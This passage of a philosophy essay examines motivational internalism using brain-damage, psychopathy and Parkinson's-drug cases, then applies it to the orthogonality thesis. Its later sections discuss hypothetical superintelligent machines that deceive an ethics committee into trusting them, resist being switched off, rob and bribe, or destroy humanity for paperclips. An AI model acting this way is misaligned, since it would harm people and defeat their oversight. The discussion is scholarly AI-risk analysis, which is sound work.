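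Roskies proposed that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She also proposed that the region connects moral thought to the brain's systems for emotion and motivation, and that damage breaks this connection. She compared the patients to people with amnesia like HM's, who cannot form new memories but still know who they are. Her proposal would explain why EVR reasoned about morality so much better than the two people injured as infants. If she is right, the link between moral belief and motivation depends on how the brain happens to be wired, so it is not a necessary link.

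Roskies is more convincing than Cholbi about belief. The weak point in her case is the claim, which Cholbi does not dispute, that the patients have no moral motivation. To refute strong internalism she needs people with none at all, but most patients injured as adults do not steal from others or attack them. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that the evidence doesn't show a complete absence of motivation, and suggests that when the patients have to decide something, they form weaker judgments than other people about what they ought to do. These judgments would then produce weaker motivation, which is outweighed by the desire for a bigger or quicker reward.

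Leary's suggestion fits EVR's remark that, after listing all his options, he still wouldn't know what to do. He had many beliefs about the options but may never have concluded that he ought to take a particular one. But an internalist could explain away any amount of indifference this way unless there is a way to measure the strength of a judgment independently of how strongly it motivates.

### The patients' answers to moral dilemmas

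Roskies and Cholbi both assumed that ventromedial patients give normal answers to moral questions. A year later, Koenigs, Young and colleagues found in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007) that this is true of most questions but not all. They tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex on both sides of the brain, twelve people with damage elsewhere, and twelve healthy people.

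The six patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143, and all six had abnormally weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. A clinician who didn't know the study's purpose rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life, using interviews and reports from their families. Five of the six, including the one with an IQ of 143, had severe impairments in all three.

Each person read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley. The other 21 were "personal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the trolley. On the non-moral scenarios and the impersonal dilemmas, the patients answered like everyone else. On the personal dilemmas, their odds of saying yes were 2.8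 times those of the healthy people and 3.3 times those of the people with other brain damage.

The patients differed from the comparison groups only on the harder personal dilemmas. In eight easy personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient said no, as did almost everyone in the comparison groups. The other 13 included whether to smother a baby to save a number of people. On each of these, a larger proportion of the patients said yes than of either comparison group, and the patients' odds of saying yes were about five times as high.

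Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected to calling this pattern "utilitarian", or favouring whatever produces the most good overall. They had asked five moral philosophers to sort the scenarios by content, and the philosophers classified only eight of the 13 hard dilemmas as clear choices between the greater good and a duty not to harm. Koenigs and colleagues therefore reanalysed their own results using the philosophers' categories. The patients chose the greater good 71% of the time, compared with 51% for healthy people and 49% for people with other brain damage. In dilemmas where the reason for doing harm was self-interest, the patients said yes to the harm only 6% of the time, about as often as healthy people (2%) and people with other brain damage (10%).

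These results make it harder to say that the patients have no moral views of their own. Someone who merely repeated what most people think would have given the usual answers to the hard dilemmas too. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients kept the explicit rules they had learned, both against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible. When the rules conflicted, the patients did not feel the horror that makes many healthy people refuse to smother the baby. On this account, feeling affects some moral judgments, but a person can make many others without much of it.

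However, the experimenters asked people what they would do, not what is right. A healthy person might think that smothering the baby is right and still say no because she couldn't bring herself to do it. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore be in motivation rather than moral judgment. We also don't know how the patients would have behaved with a real baby. In a different experiment, which did have real consequences, ventromedial patients rejected unfair offers of money unusually often, even though this left them with nothing. Koenigs and colleagues attributed this to poorly controlled anger, but whatever the cause, it shows that the patients were not indifferent to everything.

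### Moral words in inverted commas

Internalists usually answer the case of psychopaths with a reply that Cholbi declined to use for the ventromedial patients. The philosopher R. M. Hare (not Robert Hare, who designed the psychopathy checklist) noticed that people sometimes use a moral word as if it were in inverted commas. A teenager who says that swearing in front of his grandmother is "wrong" may mean only that his family calls it wrong. The philosopher Michael Smith and others hold that psychopaths talk this way about everything, including murder. If so, psychopaths never make moral judgments and cannot be counterexamples to internalism.

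Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine gathered the evidence for this reply in 2008. As Wonderly reports, they argued that psychopaths have trouble distinguishing moral from conventional rules, make exceptions of themselves when they judge what is good or bad, and misuse moral concepts in conversation. One psychopath called his mother the most beautiful person in the world, mentioned that he had stolen her jewellery as a child, and then said he had never really known "the bitch".

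This case has become weaker, since later studies found that psychopaths do about as well as other offenders on some versions of the moral/conventional task. Anecdotes about their strange remarks don't help much either, because the speakers are habitual liars who may not have meant what they said. In reply to Kennett and Fine, Roskies argued that psychopaths may think differently about moral rules and still make moral judgments, using concepts that are impaired but recognisably moral. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers the evidence inconclusive.

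Victor Kumar takes a position in between, that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent. His test of moral judgment is the ability to tell moral norms from conventional ones, which he chose to avoid assuming either internalism or externalism. On his view, psychopaths are not clear counterexamples to internalism, because they only partly make the judgments that are supposed to motivate them. But if the impairment is as small as the recent studies suggest, it is a poor explanation for how indifferent they are.

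Kumar is right that the debate needs a neutral test. If we count a judgment as moral only when it motivates, no psychopath could refute internalism, however well he understood ethics. Philosophers' intuitions about amoralists may not be neutral either. *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* points out that many philosophers have theoretical reasons to want a particular answer. For example, moral realists, who think moral beliefs represent facts independent of anyone's concerns, have trouble explaining why such beliefs should necessarily motivate.

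### Failing oneself as well as others

Jasser (2017) argues in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* that both sides of the debate describe psychopaths and patients like EVR too narrowly, because these people neglect their own interests as well as everyone else's. After his operation, EVR needed two hours to get ready for work, and on some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. Cleckley's psychopathic patient Chester hated confinement but never changed the behaviour that kept getting him locked up. In a card game with gradually worsening odds, other players withdrew, but psychopaths kept going to the end and lost their winnings.

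Jasser calls this general condition "anormativity", a lack of concern for what one ought to do, whether the "ought" comes from morality, prudence or even consistency. She quotes a man in prison for theft who, when asked if he had ever committed a violent offence, said no but added that he had once had to kill someone. The philosopher Gary Watson similarly thinks psychopaths cannot value anything, in the sense of holding themselves to a goal and criticising themselves when they fall short of it.

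Jasser concludes that neither group refutes internalism. A counterexample would be someone who sincerely makes a moral judgment but has no motivation to act on it, and she thinks these people hardly recognise that norms apply to them. She also suggests restating internalism as a claim about what a person thinks he ought to do all things considered, counting moral and prudential reasons together.

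Her diagnosis fits psychopaths better than ventromedial patients, although the checklist used to identify psychopaths produces part of the pattern seen in them. The three ventromedial patients who kept choosing card decks they had identified as bad apparently knew what they ought to do and didn't do it, which is different from failing to understand that they ought to do it. When Fellows and Farah changed the order of the cards, ventromedial patients played normally, which is hard to explain if nothing counts as a reason for them.

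Jasser has found a gap in the evidence, though. Internalism is about a person's judgment of what he himself ought to do, but Blair asked his offenders whether it was all right for a child in a story to do something, and Koenigs and colleagues asked people what they would do. Jasser says she has not seen an account of ventromedial patients that uses the word "ought".

### From internalism to a moral superintelligence

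Dung discusses an argument, developed by the mathematician Olle Häggström in 2018, that uses internalism against the orthogonality thesis.

1. Some moral truths are objective, meaning roughly that they don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
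4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally.

Each premise has respectable support. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the first premise. They were nearly evenly divided on internalism, with 41% for it and 45% against. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

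The argument depends on strong internalism. A weaker version, on which moral judgments motivate only psychologically normal people, implies nothing about a machine with an alien psychology. Dung grants the strong version but argues that it still doesn't make a superintelligence safe. He reads internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what moral knowledge will cause. Strong internalists don't deny that an ethics professor could write excellent papers and be entirely unmoved by them. They say only that such a professor isn't sincerely making moral judgments. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, they will conclude that it never really judged killing to be wrong.

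Similarly, we could define a promise as something a person makes only if he intends to keep it. This would not make con men more reliable. It would only mean that we needed another word for what they tell their victims.

Dung's machine might lack moral knowledge, but that wouldn't make it less capable in the sense Bostrom cares about. One could object that if there are moral truths and the machine cannot sincerely judge that they are true, it doesn't know everything a superintelligence is supposed to know. That may be a reason not to call it a "superintelligence", but the missing knowledge would not interfere with its plans. The machine could still predict which acts people will condemn and which arguments will persuade an ethics committee to trust it.

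A better objection is that internalism may be the best explanation of why moral beliefs usually motivate people, as Cholbi argues, rather than a claim about words. Perhaps seeing that an act is wrong is like getting a joke, where part of understanding it is finding it funny. Then an agent that fully understood morality would change. But this doesn't show that every highly intelligent agent would understand morality in that way, since one can know everything about a joke, including who will laugh and why, without finding it funny. The argument needs a further premise, that anyone who reasons well enough must acquire the kind of understanding that motivates. Kant's followers believe something like this, but it is a much stronger claim than that moral truths are knowable.

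Even with that premise, the conclusion is weak, because strong internalism guarantees only some motivation to act on a moral judgment. A machine might mind killing people about as much as most of us mind sending a thank-you letter late, and care far more about making paperclips.

Dung's reply therefore succeeds against this argument. But someone might still raise a different challenge, which Dung states himself, by showing that certain abilities can't be had or learned without certain final goals. Jasser's observation that moral and prudential motivation fail together could be a first step toward showing this. A paperclip machine has to act on judgments such as "I ought to build the factory first", and the human cases in this debate don't include a clear example of someone who reliably acts on such judgments but is indifferent to moral ones.

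But Jasser's restated internalism would not exclude the paperclip machine. If the machine judges that, all things considered, it ought to make paperclips, and it starts making them, its motivation matches its judgment. To exclude it, one would have to show that an agent cannot take its own plans seriously without taking other people's interests seriously.

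## Desires that change or disappear while reasoning survives

Some people with Parkinson's disease come closer than EVR or psychopaths to being capable people whose goals changed. EVR seems to have kept his goals but lost the ability to pursue them, and psychopaths may never have had much concern for others. Parkinson's destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation. Drugs called dopamine agonists compensate by stimulating dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them begin to gamble compulsively, or to shop, binge on food or pursue sex in ways that damage their lives. Doctors call these problems impulse control disorders.

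### New appetites on a Parkinson's drug

The best-known survey is the DOMINION study, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they randomly selected 3,090 patients from clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about four disorders. The medical news site MDedge reported the rates when Weintraub's team first presented them at a conference.

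| Disorder | Patients on an agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| At least one of the four | 17% | 7% |

A survey like this cannot show that the drug is the cause, because patients on agonists may have differed from the others to begin with. A drug manufacturer supported the study, although the result was unfavorable to agonists. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found nearly the same gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg: 15.4% of those on agonists had a problem, compared with 6.9% of the rest.

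Studies that follow patients for years find more cases. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2018) estimated that about 46% of patients in a group where agonist treatment was common developed a disorder within five years. The disorders were about four times as common in patients who had taken an agonist as in those who never had, though the true ratio could be from about 2 to 10. The risk rose with dose and length of treatment. The disorders were not strongly linked to levodopa, the other main Parkinson's drug, which the brain turns into dopamine.

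The disorders also gradually went away after patients stopped taking the agonist, which is good evidence that the drug was sustaining them. Lowering the dose is therefore the usual treatment, but *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* notes that this often makes movement worse, and *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease* adds that some patients develop a withdrawal syndrome.

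Parkinson's disease itself is unlikely to be the cause. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that unmedicated patients are less prone to addictions than other people. Agonists also raise the risk of impulse control disorders in people without Parkinson's. Doctors prescribe them for benign pituitary tumours, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026) pooled studies of 1,247 people with these tumours. Patients on an agonist had 2.4 times the odds of an impulse control disorder. The increase was clear for compulsive sexual behaviour but uncertain for gambling and shopping.

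The drugs cause these problems because, as well as acting on the circuits for movement, they stimulate a pathway that makes rewards and the signs of them attractive. This pathway runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain. Robinson and Berridge argue that it becomes sensitised in vulnerable people, reacting more and more strongly to whatever they associate with the reward. In one brain-imaging study, patients with these disorders looked at pictures related to their compulsion after a dose of levodopa. The drug released more dopamine in their brains than in those of patients without such a disorder. Most patients never develop such a disorder, and researchers cannot yet say exactly who will.

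### How skilfully patients pursue the new desires

For the orthogonality thesis, it matters whether these patients are still competent. The clearest signs that they are come from those who crave the medication itself. Some take far more levodopa than their doctors prescribe, and according to Robinson and Berridge they sometimes visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. That takes planning, and presumably some care about what they tell each neurologist. These patients don't necessarily enjoy the medication more than others do.

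It is harder to judge whether patients are concealing their behavior. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* describes a study that compared what patients volunteered with what they said in a structured interview. Few had raised the problem themselves. Doctors had been prescribing the newer agonists for several years before they noticed the connection with impulse control disorders. A man who doesn't mention his gambling may be hiding it, but he may also be ashamed of it, not think of it as a medical matter, or see nothing wrong with it.

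Some evidence suggests that the patients' judgment also suffers. *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms* reports that brain-imaging studies found weaker inhibition, and says that agonists encourage impulsive decisions. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* cites research suggesting that patients with certain frontal lobe problems are more likely to develop a disorder when they take the medication. If a patient had always been tempted by casinos and the drug only weakened his restraint, his goals would not have changed much.

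Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, tested whether impulsivity causes the disorders in outpatients without dementia. They concluded that it makes a disorder more severe but doesn't cause it. On that view, the drug creates or strengthens the desire, and poor restraint determines how much harm follows. This view fits the brain-imaging study of dopamine release, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the impulsivity or the disorder came first.

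A compulsive gambler can be competent even though he usually loses money. If he gambles for its own sake, the test of his competence is whether he can find the money and time to keep gambling, not whether he wins. Even if it ruins him, a patient who keeps several neurologists supplying him with pills is much better at getting what he wants than EVR, who could spend an afternoon failing to choose a filing system.

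There is therefore strong evidence that patients' desires changed, but weaker evidence that their reasoning stayed intact. Surveys that count compulsive gamblers are a poor way to measure how well they plan, and patients who are good at collecting prescriptions may be bad at many other things.

### The teacher with a tumour

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher with no previous record of sexual interest in children. *From Neuroscience to Law* recounts that he began to collect pornography, including some that showed children, and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter, for which he was convicted. He later went to hospital with a headache. While there, he said he was afraid he would rape his landlady, and he propositioned female staff.

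A scan showed a tumour displacing the right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eye socket, and distorting the dorsolateral cortex. After surgeons removed it, the behaviour stopped. He completed a programme for sexual compulsion and eventually returned home. About a year later his headaches came back and he secretly began collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and his symptoms subsided again after treatment.

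The behaviour appeared, disappeared and returned with the tumour, so the tumour almost certainly helped cause it. Burns and Swerdlow reported that he knew his conduct was unacceptable and had gone to some trouble to hide it. His fear about his landlady makes sense only if he thought the act would be terrible. He seems to have had the moral knowledge that philosophers have questioned in psychopaths, but it did not stop him.

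The tumour's effect on his desires is less clear. It may have given him a new sexual interest in children, or removed his control over one he had kept to himself. Burns thought the second possible, saying in CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* that the tumour might have "released some pre-existing urges". The man had denied any earlier interest, but people with such an interest have strong reason to deny it.

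His other symptoms suggest a general loss of control. He had trouble with balance and some movements, and he seemed unconcerned when he urinated on himself. He also made advances to hospital staff, who were adults. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases in which people began to abuse children after brain damage or disease, and concluded that the cases look more like general impulsivity or an excessive sex drive than a new sexual interest. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* lists the other signs in 19 cases. One man with a frontal tumour also became irritable and began exposing himself, and another lost his initiative and reasoned poorly about morality.

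These patients don't usually pursue the desire cleverly, either. *Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia* describes two men who approached children in disorganised and risky ways. One approached children in a crowded public place, and one of the children lived in his neighbourhood and could easily identify him. Good test scores don't rule out this kind of recklessness. *Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient* describes a man whose memory, language and abstract reasoning were normal, but who gave bizarre answers when he had to estimate things and never worked out a good strategy on the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that patients like EVR play badly.

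The teacher's case is better evidence about self-control than about goals. It shows that a growth in someone's head can cause him to do something he knows is wrong, but not that the growth gave the teacher a new final goal. He was also not acting skilfully when he propositioned nurses while in trouble with the law.

### Wanting without liking

Knowing what dopamine contributes to a desire would help us interpret the changes in Parkinson's patients. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge tested this using facial reactions to taste. Human babies and rats both lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter. If dopamine causes pleasure, a drug that blocks it should make rats lick their lips less at sugar.

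As Robinson and Berridge recount, it didn't. Nor did destroying 98 or 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. Rats with this damage never ate or drank on their own and would have starved without help, but when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. They could also learn to dislike a taste they had liked. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

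Berridge and Terry Robinson therefore distinguish liking, the pleasure taken in a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because they don't mean a considered wish. A smoker who has sincerely decided to quit can feel the pull at the sight of a lighter. In people too, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much they want a reward without reducing how much they like it, and apathetic Parkinson's patients give normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes.

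In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use sensitises the "wanting" system in vulnerable people, while liking stays the same or falls. A ten-year study found this pattern in drinkers who became dependent. Their wanting increased, while their liking stayed high and steady. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel and another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

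Some researchers accept the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction for stimulants such as cocaine but not for opioids. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it covers both. The separation of wanting from liking matters more for the orthogonality thesis than the range of drugs it applies to. Wanting can grow by itself, so people don't always pursue things because they expect to enjoy them. If they did, a person who found that gambling or a drug no longer gave pleasure would have a reason to stop. Because wanting can grow without pleasure, that discovery doesn't reliably weaken the desire.

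### Rats that sought salt and shocks

Experiments on rats show how quickly a desire can change while the animal's knowledge stays the same. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a certain metal lever appeared, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would soon flow into their mouths. The rats hated it. They soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signaled sugar water, and the rats approached that lever and nibbled on it.

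After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage, a state they had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. The salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them, so they could not have learned that it had become pleasant. They still associated the lever with salt, and only the state of their bodies had changed. When their salt levels returned to normal, much of the attraction disappeared.

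The experiment doesn't separate wanting from liking, because the rats liked the salt when they finally tasted it that day. It also can't rule out that the rats' final goal was a healthy body all along, and that going to the lever became a better means to it when they were short of salt. I doubt that rats have a goal that abstract. Dopamine's role is also uncertain, because *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left rats' appetite for salt unchanged.

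Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats want something that hurt them. They made cells in the rats' central amygdala, a small region involved in both fear and reward, sensitive to laser light delivered through a thin fibre. Then they put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave an electric shock when touched. Normal rats touch such a rod once or twice, then keep away from it and often try to bury it. In the experimental group, the laser came on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. These rats touched the rod about five times on the first day and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock but came back, and many chewed the rod. When an obstacle blocked their way, they climbed over it.

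In another experiment, Warlow and colleagues let rats choose between sugar and cocaine, and paired the laser with only one of them. By the fourth day, the rats chose the paired reward 87% of the time, whichever it was. Rats whose cells did not respond to the light chose the two rewards about equally. Which "addiction" a rat developed depended on which reward the experimenters paired with the laser and had nothing to do with how well the rat could reason.

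In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) tested whether the rats touched the rod because they enjoyed the laser and put up with the shocks. They let rats turn the laser on for themselves, without shocks. In one group of 19, seven never did, but those seven had touched the rod almost as often as the others, about 14 times a session compared with 17. Rats could also have received the laser without the pain by sitting close to the rod and not touching it, but none did. A dummy rod that came with the laser but gave no shock was no more attractive than usual.

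The laser could also have numbed the pain, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the rats still flinched. On a day when the laser stayed off, they soon began to avoid the rod, as if they already knew that it hurt. Nguyen and Berridge suggest that the rats "wanted" the rod as an object and not the shocks it gave them. The attraction lasted only while the laser kept coming on, and disappeared within minutes once it stopped. It can show that wanting is separate from knowledge and pleasure, but it was not a stable aim around which the rats organised their lives.

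### People who stop wanting

Damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain on which the dopamine system acts, can remove drive instead of redirecting it. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with a loss of psychic self-activation, now often called auto-activation deficit. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, they show almost no initiative, move and speak very little unprompted, lose interest in things they used to enjoy, and describe their minds as empty. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* notes that such a patient, left alone, may stay in the same place all day.

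The patients become active again for a while when somebody prompts them. Some have no other cognitive problem that tests can find. So a person can keep the ability to reason while losing nearly all motivation to use it. As Bostrom's definition would lead us to expect, these patients' intelligence does not supply a new goal when the old ones fade.

Many of these patients have also lost some reasoning ability. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits* says that the syndrome often comes with trouble organising thought and action. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who had both problems, as well as false memories, after a stroke. Even a perfect test score would prove little, because the examiner supplies the initiative that the patient lacks.

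Some inactive patients still have goals. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people with a related condition, adynamia, who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but can't get started. They resemble the stockbroker who spent his days planning a return to work. A patient with adynamia wants things too weakly to act, but can look the same to an observer as a patient whose mind feels empty and who may have stopped wanting things.

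Researchers are trying to make this more precise with current models of apathy, which weigh reward against effort. Suppose a person acts whenever *w* × *R* − *c* × *E* is greater than zero, where *R* is the expected reward, *E* is the effort required, and *w* and *c* are the weights the brain gives to each. With invented numbers, if a walk to see a friend has a reward of 10 and an effort of 4, and both weights are 1, the result is 6 and the person goes. If illness reduces *w* to 0.3, so that reward counts for less, the result is −1 and the person stays at home. If illness instead raises *c* to 3, so that effort counts for more, the result is −2 and the person also stays at home. Researchers can tell the two apart only by varying reward and effort separately.

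The model fits evidence from Parkinson's disease. Patients who can barely move sometimes run in an emergency, so they must still be able to make the movements. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* describes a proposal by Pietro Mazzoni and colleagues that loss of dopamine shifts the balance between the costs and benefits of moving fast, leaving patients with too little motivation to do so. On this account, patients run from a fire because the benefit of moving fast is so large. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* gives a related account of why patients do so little unprompted. The basal ganglia normally amplify the signal that selects one action over others, and damage to them weakens the link between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it, without necessarily changing the patient's emotional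 response to a situation.

The cost-benefit model is less helpful with Laplane's patients. It assumes that a person has already thought of visiting a friend and is weighing it up, but these patients say that nothing comes to mind. The model would have to treat thinking of something to do as an action that itself takes effort. It also doesn't explain why a prompt from someone else works so well. The prompt might add a reward, such as pleasing the doctor, or it might spare the patient the work of coming up with the idea.

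Apathy and impulse control disorders seem to involve some of the same mechanisms. Untreated Parkinson's patients tend to want too little, while some who take dopamine agonists want certain things far too much. The same person can move from one state to the other when their prescription changes. This is hard to explain if desires follow from how well someone reasons, unless each change in prescription also changes the person's reasoning by the right amount in the right direction.

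### Whether a compulsion is a goal

These cases come closer to a changed goal than ventromedial damage does. EVR's failures were scattered, and no new aim explains them. A patient who starts gambling while taking an agonist keeps returning to it, and that aim explains much of his conduct. Addiction is an even clearer example. Robinson and Berridge quote a description of addicts having to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate the purchase, often in difficult circumstances and with different problems each day. This is the kind of means-ends reasoning Bostrom has in mind, and it serves an aim that may be wrecking the person's life.

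But many of these people hate what they are doing. If a woman resists a craving for weeks, gives in and is wretched afterwards, it seems unfair to say that her goal was to take the drug. One might say that her goal was to stay sober and that the craving happened to her, like a cramp during a race.

A cramp is a poor comparison for addiction, because addicts can often hold out when they have a good enough reason to. They also contribute a great deal to what they do, whereas Aristotle counted an act as compelled when the person contributes nothing to it, as when a strong wind carries him off. Robbins, who explains addiction as a habit, has compared addictive urges to the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which involve no motive. Robinson and Berridge doubt that anyone has ever gone out and bought drugs in the way that people twitch. They propose that addiction is a "motivational compulsion", which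 distorts a person's choices rather than bypassing them, and they compare it to starvation. A starving man eats because he wants to, and although he may resist food once or twice, few people could resist it every time.

But an agent can have a final goal, in Bostrom's sense, without approving of it. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* makes the same point about Robinson and Berridge's theory, in which an addict's brain gives the drug the highest value whether or not he consciously endorses this. A desire that someone regrets can still be a goal, and the regret may show only that he has another goal that conflicts with it.

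A better version of the objection is that addicts take the drug to stop the discomfort of craving it. The drug would then be an instrumental goal, and the final goal would be relief, which is an ordinary thing to want. This is true of some people. But many relapse months after withdrawal has ended, when they are not in distress, and the cocaine users who preferred a dose they couldn't feel got no noticeable relief from it. In such cases, people seem to want the drug for itself.

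The objection is stronger when it concerns how desires change over time. Cravings come and go with their triggers. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, when smoking is impossible, but the craving returns as the plane nears its destination. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would keep planning to make them even when it temporarily couldn't. Between cravings, an addict may use all his intelligence to fight the addiction, by throwing away a dealer's number or asking his family to look after his money. Someone who seeks the drug on Friday night and tries to quit on Monday morning is better described as a capable agent with two opposed goals, who pursues neither for long, than as a capable agent with one bad goal.

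This limits what we can learn from the regretful patients. They show that a strong desire can arise in a person who still reasons well enough to see that it is bad for him, and that seeing this doesn't remove it. His regret shows that the goal is badly specified by the standard of his own values, but it also makes him a divided agent, and Bostrom's thesis is about agents whose intelligence serves their final goals.

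Patients who feel no regret would be better examples. Doctors could identify them by explaining what the drug has done, offering a lower dose that would not affect the patient's movement, and seeing who refuses. A man who understood that the tablets had made him a gambler, and who wanted to stay one, would have a new goal in the full sense, though it might no longer count as badly specified by his own values. The patients who go from one neurologist to another for extra levodopa come closest to this, since they are using their reasoning to protect the craving. But collecting prescriptions doesn't show whether they would still defend the craving when calm, which depends on how well they can examine their own desires.

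## Whether intelligence corrects false beliefs and bad aims

A man whose medication has made him a gambler may never ask himself whether he wants to be one. A very intelligent agent presumably would ask, and many people expect that it would then drop a worthless aim. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) use this expectation to argue against the usual case for AI risk. People can step back from a goal, judge it and change it, sometimes on ethical grounds, so they argue that an intellect that far outdoes people at nearly everything should be able to do the same. A machine intelligent enough to take over the world would then also be able to see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile.

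### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The usual case for AI risk rests on two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon accept both, but think each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". In their view, a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, meaning the whole range of human abilities and more, while the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. The argument is therefore invalid on their reading, because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises. They still think machines with only instrumental intelligence could do a great deal of damage.

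Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it would look beyond the board and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But the same people don't suppose it would realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They compare the program people fear to a general rather than a foot soldier. A foot soldier only looks for good ways to follow his orders, but a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and a good one may see that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war.

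But the general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war, so he has changed only his means. A better example of changing an aim would be a general who came to doubt that the war was worth winning. A general could be brilliant at moving between battles without ever having that doubt.

### Being able to revise a goal and having a reason to

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the case for AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can. He leaves open how often it would do so, but doubts that reflection would change those goals. As Dung also argued, a paperclip machine that considered preserving ecosystems instead would judge the change by how many paperclips would result.

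In exceptional cases a machine may change its own goal, as in the story by Miller and colleagues about a machine that bargains with its programmers. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. A stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts ecology as its goal. If the paperclip machine agrees, the stronger one will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain. The paperclip machine rewrites its goal because it calculates that doing so will lead to more paperclips.

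The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper measure, and then to switch. This answer is consistent, but it makes it impossible by definition for an agent to give up a final goal because the goal is worthless, since any agent that seems to do so must have had a different final goal all along. Whether the machines people build will have the simple goal or the conditional one is a question of fact that can't be settled by definition.

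He also has an answer about the Go program, which distinguishes thoughts a program can consider from thoughts it can come to believe. Either kind could be called "accessible" to the program. A superintelligence could consider any thought we can, but greater intelligence makes false beliefs harder to arrive at, which is why a clever machine would not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing everyone is bad" means that it leads to fewer wins at Go, the program may rightly conclude that the claim is false. But if it means that killing everyone reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the program could well believe the claim and carry on regardless.

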